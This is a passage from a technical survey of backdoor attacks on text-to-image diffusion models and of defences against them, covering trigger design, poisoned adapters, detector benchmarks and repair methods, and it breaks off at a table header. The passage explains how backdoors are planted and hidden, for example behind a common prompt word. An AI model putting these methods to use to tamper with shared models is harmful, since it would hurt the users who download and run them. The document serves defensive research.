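*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* introduced BadT2I, which trains the denoiser to add a patch, replace an object or add a style when the trigger is present. The paper argues that attacks on the text encoder have limited control over the picture because they leave the diffusion process untouched. A BadT2I attacker needs control of the training program and a general set of captioned images, such as part of LAION, but no specially made pairs of triggers and target pictures. The method needs a fairly large amount of computation because it adjusts all 860 million weights of the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a later comparison in the paper on MasqLoRA, an adapter attack described below, BadT2I succeeded in 75.2% of cases.

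Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, showed that an attacker can change a denoiser without training it at all. EvilEdit alters only the tables in the cross-attention layers that turn the encoder's output into keys and values. If W is one of the original tables and W′ the edited one, the aim is

W′ · c(dog) ≈ W · c(cat)

where c(dog) and c(cat) are the encoder's outputs for the two words. The rest of the denoiser then receives the information it would normally get for a cat. The attacker needs the weights but no data, and the edit takes about one second on an ordinary consumer graphics card. It changes 2.2% of the weights, and Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%. The backdoor still worked up to 90% of the time after 1,500 steps of further training on all the weights, so a user who fine-tunes a downloaded model can't assume that this removes a backdoor.

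The trigger can be a phrase whose separate words still work normally. When "beautiful cat" is the trigger, the edit preserves the normal behaviour of "beautiful" and "cat", so testing either word alone would show nothing wrong. In another example, a request for a stop sign produces a speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues warn that someone might use such pictures to train a system that recognises traffic signs. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (2026) also discusses the danger that one tampered generator can pass a backdoor to many models trained on its pictures.

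Attacks that do require training are also becoming faster and less memory-intensive. In *STEDiff*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that only some of the denoising steps matter for planting a backdoor. Their method trained up to 15 times as fast as earlier methods and used 82% less graphics memory.

### Personalisation files

Personalising a finished model means teaching it a new subject from a handful of pictures. Two common methods are textual inversion and DreamBooth, which adjusts the model's weights. In *Personalization as a Shortcut*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) used such methods to attach the wrong subject to a word. For example, an attacker could teach the model that an invented word for a breed of dog means a particular cat.

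Some attacks introduce a new word, while others give existing words a new meaning. The first kind has been found to be more effective and harder to notice, because a new word doesn't change what other words mean and users are unlikely to type it by accident. The attacker needs a few pictures and access to the model. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it took five pictures and about two minutes, and succeeded in 74.6% of cases on average.

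Legitimate personalisation files also come with a special word, so a tampered one looks much the same, except that its description doesn't match what the word produces. A file that contains only the numbers for one word affects only prompts that include that word, whereas a full model altered by DreamBooth can affect any prompt.

### Adapters

Users expect an adapter to change the model's output, which makes it a convenient place to hide a backdoor. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, built MasqLoRA, an adapter that, once loaded, improves pictures of cars as advertised but makes the model draw something else when the prompt says "cool car". The attacker needs a public base model, a small set of ordinary pictures for the advertised function and a few pictures for the backdoor.

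The researchers first trained a normal adapter on poisoned data, but it produced the target only about 5% of the time. "Car" and "cool car" are close together in feature space, and an adapter has few adjustable numbers to separate them, so training it to produce cats for "cool car" interfered with training it to produce cars for "car". MasqLoRA avoids this by also training the text encoder's response to the trigger, which moves "cool car" away from "car" and close to "cat". It succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over cats, dogs and planes as targets.

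Poisoned data can still work when the trigger is an ordinary phrase, even though the plain adapter failed. Naseh and colleagues, whose work on bias appears earlier, used pairs of everyday words as triggers and succeeded, although their targets were details such as a red tie rather than a different object.

Lyu and colleagues also hid backdoors in adapters for art styles. The trigger was the common prompt word "high-quality" placed before the style's name, so users could set off the backdoor without the attacker's involvement. In tests with six styles and six kinds of unsafe image, prompts containing the trigger produced the unsafe content 75% to 88% of the time.

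The backdoors still worked most of the time when the researchers loaded several adapters at once, as many people do. With four tampered object adapters, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6%, and with four style adapters it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. Ordinary pictures also matched their prompts less well, but the researchers did not test four clean adapters together, so the decline may have nothing to do with the backdoors.

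An attacker who trains the backdoor too strongly leaves a fault that ordinary use would reveal. If training pulls "cool car" too far towards "cat", for example, plain "car" begins to produce cats as well. A careful attacker can avoid this.

*When LoRA Betrays* presents MasqLoRA as the first systematic backdoor attack that uses a separate adapter file, though VillanDiffusion had already used adapters to plant backdoors in 2023. MasqLoRA adds a disguise by using an adapter that does its advertised job and a natural phrase as the trigger.

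### Whether a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger

Most papers on these attacks report that the altered model behaves normally without the trigger. Struppek and colleagues found no loss of quality in pictures from ordinary prompts, and Chen and colleagues found that average scores for image quality and prompt matching barely changed. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, show that such averages can miss a serious fault.

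In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the Rickrolling attack damaged the black-and-white style it was meant to produce. Given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", without any trigger, the tampered model produced a colour picture.

To measure the damage, they compared the clean and tampered encoders on the same prompt x:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_tampered(x))

Here f is the encoder's output, and cos measures how closely two outputs point in the same direction. The drift is 0 if the direction hasn't changed. The researchers compared 120 prompts related to each target with 120 unrelated ones. The average drift of related prompts was 9.4 times that of unrelated ones for the black-and-white target, 3.2 times for a blurred style, and only 1.5 times for a dog.

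Their explanation starts from the two aims of the attack. One training term pulls many different triggered prompts towards the target, while the other holds ordinary captions in place. The encoder has to bend somewhere to satisfy both, and it bends most in the area around the target. If x₀ is the target phrase and δ a small change in its wording, the change in the encoder's output is approximately

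Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J · δ

The first term on the right stays small because the attack uses the target phrase as a fixed point. J measures how quickly the change grows as the wording moves away from that phrase. In the tampered encoder, this growth was faster around the target style than elsewhere and concentrated in a few directions. The encoding of "grayscale photo" can therefore change a lot even if the encoding of "black and white photo" hardly changes.

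The pictures also changed. A clean CLIP model scored how well each picture matched its prompt. Scores for unrelated prompts stayed about the same, but those for black-and-white prompts fell by as much as 0.10, about a third of the usual score. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

Earlier tests missed the problem because they used general captions, few of which mention the target. Suppose one test caption in 200 describes a black-and-white picture, and the score for each of those captions falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The average over all captions then falls by only 0.0005, too little to notice.

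For the dog target, related and unrelated prompts showed no significant difference in how well the pictures matched. Chen and Zhu point to greater losses among the worst-affected dog prompts, but the evidence is weak. At the worst 5%, the score fell by 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the worst 1%, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. Textual inversion, which leaves the encoder's weights alone, caused little drift even with the black-and-white target. The study did not cover backdoors planted in the denoiser by other methods.

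A backdoored model therefore usually behaves normally on average, but it may not do so on every prompt without a trigger. A tester who has the original text encoder can compare it with the suspect one on a wide range of styles, naming each style in several ways. A large change around one style would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of tampering. Chen and Zhu found that harmless fine-tuning on general captions caused little change on general prompts, but an honest uploader who trains on one style may well shift that style too. Finding no drift is even weaker evidence that a model is clean, since the dog backdoor left so few signs.

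### Results on older and newer models

Much of this research used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Several groups have since repeated the attacks on SDXL, and a few have tested newer models. The table gives the range of success rates measured by Li et al., Chen et al. and Lyu et al., mostly for replacing one object with another. A dash means none of the three reported a figure.

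| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (text encoder) | 90–99% | 79–98% | 100% |
| TWIST (text encoder) | 91–100% | 98% | – |
| BadT2I (denoiser) | 75% | – | – |
| EvilEdit (cross-attention) | 0–100% | 13–46% | – |
| Personalisation | 75–100% | 6–50% | – |
| MasqLoRA (adapter) | 99.8% | 99.6% | – |
| MELT (adapters for text encoders) | 100% | 100% | 99% |

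Attacks on the text encoder have carried over best to newer models. EvilEdit and personalisation attacks did much worse on SDXL than the best results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The main evidence for noise triggers comes from small models that do not take prompts, and the drift finding comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Li and colleagues showed that changing one of FLUX's two text encoders can make the model generate a cat instead of a dog. Chen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Their result is a reason to expect the same weakness in its successor, Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they did not test that model.

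Reported success rates for a single attack vary widely. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, EvilEdit succeeded in 100% of cases for Chen and colleagues, 98.3% for Lyu and colleagues, and none in one comparison by Li and colleagues. Each group was comparing EvilEdit with its own method, and the three used different triggers and targets. A published success rate therefore applies to one combination of model, trigger and target, and is a poor guide to others. A low average also understates the risk, because an attacker can try several combinations in private and upload only the one that works.

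## Detecting a backdoor in a model or a prompt

Someone who adopts an image generator can examine the model file for signs of a backdoor before using it. Once the model is running, they can also check each prompt for a trigger and withhold the image if they find one.

Checking the model could show whether it has a backdoor before anyone uses it, but the defender has to search without knowing the trigger or the target. Checking prompts is easier, because a triggered prompt activates the backdoor and the detector can measure the effects. However, a prompt detector cannot find a backdoor until someone submits the trigger, so a month without an alarm may mean that the model is clean or that the attacker has not used the backdoor yet.

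Papers use different names for these tasks. Many call a check of prompts or starting noise "input-level". *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, also uses "input-level" for detecting suspicious models, and "model-level" for methods that remove a backdoor.

### Reconstructing a trigger from shifted noise

Elijah (2023) and TERD (2024) look for backdoors whose trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. They rely on the consistent shift that such a pattern causes in the denoiser's predictions. In simplified form,

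mean of D(ε + r) − mean of D(ε) ≈ λ · r

where D is the denoiser's prediction at the noisiest step, ε is random noise, r is the trigger pattern and λ is a number that depends on the attack. Averaging over many samples cancels the random part of the predictions and leaves the shift.

The defender doesn't know r, so a program starts with an arbitrary pattern and adjusts it until the two sides match as closely as possible. The defender can add the result to several samples of noise and generate a picture from each. If the model has a backdoor with a fixed target and the reconstruction is good, every sample gives the target, whereas a clean model gives pictures that differ from one another.

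The reconstructed pattern also helps to check individual inputs, because ordinary noise rarely resembles it. In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested TERD on two attacks with noise triggers, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff. TERD scored 1.00 for precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the share of triggers it finds) and AUROC. The generators were small, and TERD works only on models that take no prompt. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that Elijah and TERD often failed to reconstruct the trigger when the poison rate was low or the trigger was complex.

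### Looking for text backdoors in the weights

Reconstructing a trigger is much harder when it is text. A program can adjust a noise pattern slightly and see whether the match improves, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Trying every possibility takes too long. At seven seconds per picture, testing each of the 50 million word pairs in a 10,000-word vocabulary once would take about 11 years on one graphics card.

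STEDF detects backdoors by looking for traces of how they were planted. Pan and colleagues published it together with STEBA, their fast method for planting backdoors. They found that planting a backdoor makes changes build up abnormally in some of the weights, and that its effects are uneven across the denoising steps. STEDF models both signs and detects up to 99.8% of backdoors, but that figure doesn't measure how often it flags clean models. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes some weights more than others, so a convincing test has to include many models fine-tuned without a backdoor.

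A simpler check is to compare a model's files with the original publisher's copies. If the text encoder's file matches exactly, the uploader has not added a backdoor to it. This works for every component the uploader had no reason to change, but not for one they openly fine-tuned.

### Similar pictures from varied prompts

UFID, Guan and colleagues' method, works without access to the model's internals. It adds unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man", to the prompt, generates four pictures and measures how similar they are in feature space. The added phrases change a clean model's pictures considerably, but if a trigger makes the model produce one fixed image, the four pictures are nearly identical. UFID flags the prompt when the similarity across all six pairs of pictures exceeds a limit set using clean prompts.

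UFID relies on the trigger determining most of the picture. This holds when the backdoor produces a fixed image, but not when it adds a small patch, changes the style or replaces an object. A backdoor that turns dogs into cats can still produce a cat on a bench, with Iron Man or in a kitchen. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID becomes less reliable when the attacker's pictures are as varied as clean ones. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96 for VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed image, but only 0.81 to 0.82 for a personalisation attack.

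*DADet* (2025) covers generators that take an image as input and also looks for unusually uniform results. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for backdoors.

### Attention maps and neuron activations

T2IShield (2024) examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word. In a clean model, the map for "dog" highlights the dog and the map for "bench" highlights the bench. A trigger that overrides the rest of the prompt makes the other words' maps resemble its own, because every word now contributes to the target image. One version of T2IShield measures how much the maps differ overall, and another compares their structure in more detail. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) extends this by tracking how the maps change during denoising.

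NaviT2I, presented by Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), removes one word at a time and measures how much the activations, the outputs of the denoiser's internal layers, change. It skips very common words such as "the". For each remaining word k it calculates

Vₖ = change in activations / change in the encoded prompt

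Removing an important word naturally changes the picture, so dividing by the change in the encoded prompt keeps such words from looking suspicious. The prompt's score is the largest value divided by the average of the values below the top quarter. Suppose six words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The average without the top two is 1.0, so the score is 4. If the largest value were 1.3 instead, the score would be 1.3.

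NaviT2I measures activations only at the first denoising step, because the prompt has the most influence in the early steps. Zhai and colleagues showed this by switching between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through generation. The image matched whichever prompt came first, even when the other was used for more of the steps. Stopping after one step also saves time. A typical prompt takes about 1.2 seconds to check, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

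SET, described by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturbs the attention calculation on purpose. If S contains the attention scores and V the information that each word contributes, the changed response is

R(λ) = softmax(λ · S) · V

where softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. With λ = 1, the model works normally. A small λ makes each region take information from all the words more evenly, and a large one makes it rely on the word with the highest score. Close to λ = 1, the average change in the response is roughly Γ · (λ − 1)², and Γ usually differs between clean and triggered prompts. It can be higher or lower for triggered prompts depending on the attack, so SET learns the normal range from 1,000 clean prompts and flags departures in either direction.

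### Learning what normal denoising looks like

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, follow the noise that the denoiser predicts during generation. Neighbouring steps normally give similar predictions. When a trigger redirects the picture towards the target, the predictions can change abruptly, which appears as a jump in

TNCₜ = mean squared difference between the predictions at steps t and t − 1

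The method uses 500 clean prompts to measure the average and spread at each step, and raises an alarm if any step exceeds its limit. Checking more steps makes a false alarm more likely. With 30 independent steps and a limit of three standard deviations at each, about 4% of clean prompts would exceed the limit at one or more steps. Wang and colleagues therefore set the limits between 2.5 and 6 standard deviations, with looser limits at later steps, where clean prompts vary little.

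The method is meant for an outside auditor who can't access the model's weights. The company running the model gives the auditor the predicted noise, which the model produces anyway. The clean prompts and the prompts under test must use the same guidance setting, because guidance changes the size of the predictions. Comparing prompts across different settings sharply reduced the method's accuracy.

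NDDL, published in September 2026 by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, combines several signals. At each denoising step it summarises the attention maps, the unfinished image and the predicted noise in a list of numbers rₜ. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next list from the current one. The error at each step is

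Eₜ = (1/d) · ‖rₜ₊₁ − predicted rₜ₊₁‖²

where d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short groups of steps and uses the largest average as the prompt's score, so that a brief disturbance doesn't disappear in the average for the whole generation.

The paper also gives a condition for detection to succeed. Suppose the network's prediction error, measured as a distance, is at most η in normal denoising, and the backdoor adds a disturbance of size δ. The error is then at most η for a clean prompt and at least δ − η for a triggered one. These ranges are certain not to overlap only when δ is more than 2η, so detection could miss a backdoor that disturbs denoising only slightly.

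In tests on the BadT2I attack, combining the three signals gave 99% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for attention maps alone, 59.5% for the unfinished image and 58.7% for the predicted noise. The middle steps were the most useful and the early ones the least. NaviT2I relies entirely on the first step, but it measures something different, so both findings can be right. When the disturbance appears also depends on the attack. Wang and colleagues found that a personalisation backdoor made with DreamBooth hardly affected the early steps and disturbed the noise mainly in later ones. NaviT2I's accuracy on this backdoor was 52.7%, little better than guessing.

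| Method | What it judges | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah | Model | Weights |
| TERD | Model or starting noise | Weights |
| STEDF | Model, and also prompts in the NDDL tests | Weights and results from the denoising steps |
| UFID | Prompt | Finished pictures and some clean prompts |
| T2IShield | Prompt | Attention maps |
| NaviT2I | Prompt | Activations at the first step and some clean prompts |
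| SET | Prompt | Control of the attention layers and about 1,000 clean prompts |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Prompt | Predicted noise and 500 clean prompts |
| NDDL | Prompt | Attention maps, unfinished images, predicted noise and clean prompts |

Someone who runs a downloaded model can use any of these methods that suits the model's design. A customer of a closed online service can use only UFID, unless the company shares more than the generated images.

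### The broadest comparison

The NDDL study compared five detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of five attacks, Li and colleagues used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion. The table gives each detector's accuracy, the share of prompts it classified correctly, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
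|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

NDDL and STEDF are nearly equal on the first three attacks. They differ most on STEBA, which is surprising because STEDF and STEBA come from the same paper. The gap is even wider on SDXL, where NDDL scores 97.2% and STEDF scores 83.3%.

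There is less evidence about detection on newer model designs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Li and colleagues tested only Rickrolling, a backdoor in the text encoder. NDDL's accuracy was 91.2%, NaviT2I's was 83.8% and UFID's was 42.2%. On PixArt-α, which also uses a transformer, the figures were 92.3%, 85.5% and 52.5%. T2IShield was designed for the older U-Net and, according to Zhai and colleagues, can't run on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

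UFID's reported score below 50% is correct. Zhai and colleagues also found that UFID performed close to chance on Stable Diffusion 3.5. They explain that small changes to the prompt greatly change this model's pictures, so adding a phrase can produce varied pictures even when the trigger is present. UFID counts that variety as a sign of a clean prompt.

NaviT2I's result on Stable Diffusion 3.5 agrees with its own paper, which gives 88.7% when the backdoor replaces the whole picture and 74.3% when it changes the style. But Wang and colleagues measured only about 51% for NaviT2I on the related Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They used BadT2I, which changes the denoiser instead of the text encoder, so a detector that works on one kind of backdoor in a new model may fail on another. In the same test, Backdoor Sentinel's accuracy was 76.7% for a one-token trigger and 85.4% for a sentence. Models of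 this design don't predict noise directly, so the researchers compared successive unfinished images instead.

### Why the papers disagree

Four research groups have tested UFID, T2IShield and NaviT2I on BadT2I and EvilEdit and got very different results. The first three columns are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and use the more detailed version of T2IShield, and the last column is for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

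| Attack and detector | Zhai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues (SET) | Li and colleagues (NDDL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I: UFID | 47.1% | 50.9% | 50.1% | 71.5% |
| BadT2I: T2IShield | 53.4% | 50.9% | 97.0% | 84.8% |
| BadT2I: NaviT2I | 91.4% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| EvilEdit: UFID | 47.2% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| EvilEdit: T2IShield | 50.8% | 49.1% | 49.7% | 85.3% |
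| EvilEdit: NaviT2I | 71.7% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 94.8% |

For EvilEdit, three groups found UFID and T2IShield close to guessing and NaviT2I only moderately useful, but the NDDL study reports much higher scores for all three detection methods. The version of Stable Diffusion doesn't explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues also tested NaviT2I on version 1.5 and measured 66.1%. The choice of threshold doesn't explain it either, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and NaviT2I's AUROC for EvilEdit was 0.955 in the NDDL study but between 0.71 and 0.86 in the others.

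The prompts are a more likely cause. The other three groups used short descriptions of photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, which differ from the prompts people write for image generators. The clean prompts also differed. Zhai and colleagues compared "beautiful cat" with other prompts about cats, so the detector had to recognise the trigger itself. Wang and colleagues used "beautiful dog" as the trigger and clean prompts that didn't mention dogs, so a detector could partly succeed by reacting to the subject.

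Detection accuracy also depends on how often the attack succeeds. When a trigger fails, the model may behave almost normally, leaving little to detect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, EvilEdit produced its target for only 46.8% of triggered prompts. Zhai and colleagues kept only prompts that activated EvilEdit, which may explain why they measured a somewhat higher accuracy for NaviT2I.

None of this fully explains the difference, but if the detectors NDDL was compared with scored unusually high because the test was easier, NDDL's own 98.5% on EvilEdit may also be higher than it would be on other prompts. The order of the detectors is better supported than the percentages, since NaviT2I scored higher than UFID on both attacks in all four studies.

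The original papers also tested their methods on attacks that suited them. According to figures that Guan and colleagues took from the T2IShield paper, T2IShield detected 95% of triggered prompts for VillanDiffusion and 85% for Rickrolling, with precision of 80% and 96% respectively. Both attacks can replace the whole image, which T2IShield's signal requires. In these tests, BadT2I adds only a patch, and EvilEdit replaces only one object.

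### Finding the trigger within a prompt

Once a detector flags a prompt, the defender will want to know which words caused the alarm. NDDL replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "with", and calculates

Cᵢ = S(prompt) − median of S(prompt with word i replaced)

where S is the anomaly score. If replacing a word makes the score drop sharply, the word is probably part of the trigger. With "cool car", replacing either word should deactivate the backdoor, so both should stand out. Using the median of several replacements reduces the influence of any replacement that happens to disturb the picture by itself.

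Li and colleagues counted how often each method found every word of the trigger on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Whole sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

Sentence triggers are harder to find because the method has to identify every word, and replacing only one may not fully deactivate the backdoor. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL found 87.5% of Rickrolling triggers and NaviT2I found 75.5%. Testing nine replacements for each word in a ten-word prompt also requires 90 further generations, which take more than ten minutes at seven seconds each, so the search is better suited to an investigation than to checking every prompt.

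### False alarms when triggers are rare

About half the prompts in these tests contained a trigger, but almost none will in real use. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, one in 10,000 of them contains a trigger, and the detector misclassifies 2% of both clean and triggered prompts, which is close to NDDL's error rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| | Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
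| With a trigger | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 19,998 | 979,902 |

The detector finds nearly all the triggers, but only about one alarm in 205 is correct. Blocking every flagged prompt would stop 98 triggered requests but also refuse about 20,000 harmless ones. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because the detector classifies 98% of these prompts correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly.

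The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct. A test with 1,000 clean prompts can't confirm such a low rate. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million prompts.

Some published thresholds flag many more clean prompts. NaviT2I flags scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If the scores follow a normal curve, as the method assumes, this flags about 11.5% of clean prompts, or 115,000 in a million. The low threshold also helps explain why the paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for one Rickrolling attack but an accuracy of only 91.2%. The detector ranks nearly all the triggered prompts above the clean ones, but some clean prompts still score above the threshold. A service can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more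 triggers.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. The service could compare each flagged picture with the one the original model generates from the same prompt and starting noise. Generating these extra pictures would add only about 2% to the service's total. This comparison works best when the suspect model is supposed to be an unmodified copy. A second detector could also help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If each were wrong 2% of the time, requiring both to raise an alarm would leave about 96 true alarms and 400 false ones. But two detectors that both examine attention maps will probably make some of the same mistakes.

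The service can also look for what flagged prompts have in common, since triggered prompts share the trigger while false alarms should involve many different words. If 98 of 20,000 flagged prompts contain the same Cyrillic letter and hardly any unflagged prompts do, that letter is a much stronger clue than any single alarm. A trigger that is a common phrase would be harder to spot this way because it also appears in many clean prompts.

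### Tests on known attacks

SET, Backdoor Sentinel and NDDL learn only from clean prompts, so in principle they can detect attacks that nobody has seen before, an advantage over a list of known triggers. But the researchers still had to choose what to measure and which settings to use, and known attacks can influence those choices. The NDDL study, for example, compared signals, denoising steps and averaging periods by their accuracy on BadT2I.

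Earlier detectors have done worse on attacks outside their original tests. NaviT2I averaged 89.3% over eight versions of published attacks in its own paper, but was near chance on the DreamBooth backdoor. In the SET study, when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, the older detectors scored between 40.1% and 52.1%, and SET scored 64.9%. SET's AUROC on those prompts was 0.929, so its scores mostly separated triggered prompts from clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A defender can't easily correct the threshold without examples of the unknown trigger.

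The defence papers' own tests, including those by Guan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, show that attacks designed against a known detector can make that detector less effective, though this often weakens the attack or reduces picture quality.

Detectors that learn from clean prompts also depend on those prompts being free of the trigger. They probably are if the trigger is a rare character, but not if it is a common prompt word such as "high-quality", which Lyu and colleagues used as a trigger in adapters for art styles. If the word appears often in the clean set, the detector may learn to treat the backdoor's effects as normal. Poison without a trigger is a bigger problem, because a model that adds a logo to ordinary pictures also adds it for the clean prompts, so the detector has no normal behaviour to compare with.

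Anyone choosing a detector should look for independent tests on the model design they use and the kind of backdoor they want to detect. Results on attacks published after the detector are especially useful, because those attacks can't have influenced its design.

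## Removing a backdoor and testing whether it is gone

Someone who finds signs of a backdoor can discard the model, rebuild it from a trusted copy or try to repair it. Discarding it is the safest choice, and the owner loses little if the original publisher still offers the same model, but loses more after spending months fine-tuning it. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) argues for repair because discarding a model also throws away everything useful it has learned.

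To rebuild the model, the owner takes a clean copy of the base model and repeats the fine-tuning on data they have checked. This removes a backdoor that came with the downloaded weights, but it requires the data and the computing time.

Continuing to train the suspect model is not an adequate substitute. An and colleagues fine-tuned a tampered model on 10% of its original clean data, and the trigger still produced the target almost every time. Clean data contains no triggered inputs, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to them. Training on clean preference ratings can weaken the effect of earlier poisoning without necessarily removing it, as a later section describes.

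Repair therefore makes most sense for a model with abilities that its owner can't easily recreate.

### How researchers measure a repair

A repair should stop the trigger from working and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The BackdoorDM benchmark, by Lin and colleagues, includes metrics for both.

| Measure | Prompts | What it measures | After a good repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Triggered | Share of pictures that show the target | Close to 0% |
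| Preservation success rate | Triggered | Share of the other requested details that appear | High |
| Clean accuracy | Ordinary | Share of all requested details that appear | Unchanged |
| FID | Ordinary | Difference between a set of generated pictures and a reference set | No higher |
| CLIP score | Ordinary | How closely each picture matches its prompt | No lower |

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the average and spread of two sets of pictures in feature space. Its value depends on the reference pictures, the number of samples and the generation settings, so FID scores from different studies aren't comparable.

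Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the first three measures. Suppose a backdoor turns dogs into cats and the triggered prompt is for a dog on a bench. GPT-4o checks whether the picture contains a cat, which counts towards attack success, and whether it contains a bench, which counts towards preservation. The Rickrolling attack produced the cat in 96.8% of pictures but kept only 5.5% of the other details. EvilEdit produced it in 61.1% and kept 85.3%.

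A backdoor's measured success rate depends on which judge is used. EvilEdit's was 37.1% with an ordinary image classifier, compared with 61.1% with a different judge. A defender who switched judges after a repair could mistake such a difference for evidence that the repair had worked.

### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

To repair a model, Elijah needs the weights and the noise trigger it has reconstructed, τ. The program keeps an unchanged copy of the tampered denoiser, D₀, and trains the working version, D, to reduce

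L = ‖D(ε + τ) − D₀(ε)‖ + ‖D(ε) − D₀(ε)‖ + L_clean

averaged over random noise ε. The part with τ pulls the response to triggered noise towards the normal response. The middle part holds the response to ordinary noise in place, because otherwise the model could close the gap by moving its normal behaviour towards the backdoor. L_clean is the usual training error on clean pictures, which preserves quality during longer training. The clean pictures can come from the tampered model itself, since it draws normally without the trigger. In one test, these worked as well as real ones.

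An and colleagues tested Elijah on three attacks, using 296 tampered models and 151 clean ones. Attack success fell by 99% on average, while FID rose by 3%. In individual groups of models, the change in FID ranged from a 31% fall to a 17% rise.

Lin and colleagues got more mixed results. They measured attack success by the average squared difference between the generated picture and the target, so a successful repair should raise that difference. The figures after repair are the original scores plus the published changes.

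| Attack | Difference from target, before | After Elijah | FID, before | After Elijah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.2 | 18.9 |

Elijah worked well on BadDiffusion but did little against TrojDiff, although An and colleagues had reported complete removal for that attack. Different triggers and settings may explain why the results disagree. The most worrying case is InviBackdoor, which uses a noise pattern too faint to see. After the repair, the model's ordinary pictures were much better but the backdoor was as strong as before, so an owner who judged the repair by picture quality would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

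### Pruning channels and editing words

*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) also first reconstructs a noise trigger. It then prunes the channels (groups of connected weights) that the backdoor relies on and trains the remaining network to restore its normal quality. According to the paper, this kind of pruning can eliminate a backdoor completely, but the best amount to prune varies greatly between attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack could therefore prune too little or too much.

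Removing too much can ruin a model. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a different pruning method, ANP, on models made by merging others. ANP reduced attack success to zero, but the average FID on small images was 243, compared with about 51 for clean models.

For triggers in the prompt, T2IShield needs a flagged prompt and the word in it that acts as the trigger. It then makes the same kind of edit as EvilEdit, but to give this word no more effect than an empty prompt:

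W′ · c(trigger) ≈ W · c(empty prompt)

Here c is again the text encoder's output, and W and W′ are the original and edited cross-attention weights.

Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield on attacks that replace a dog with a cat. They also tested a defence that leaves the model unchanged and replaces words in the prompt with synonyms to try to break the trigger. The scores after each defence are again the original scores plus the published changes.

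| Attack | Attack success, before | After T2IShield | With synonyms | Clean accuracy, before | After T2IShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
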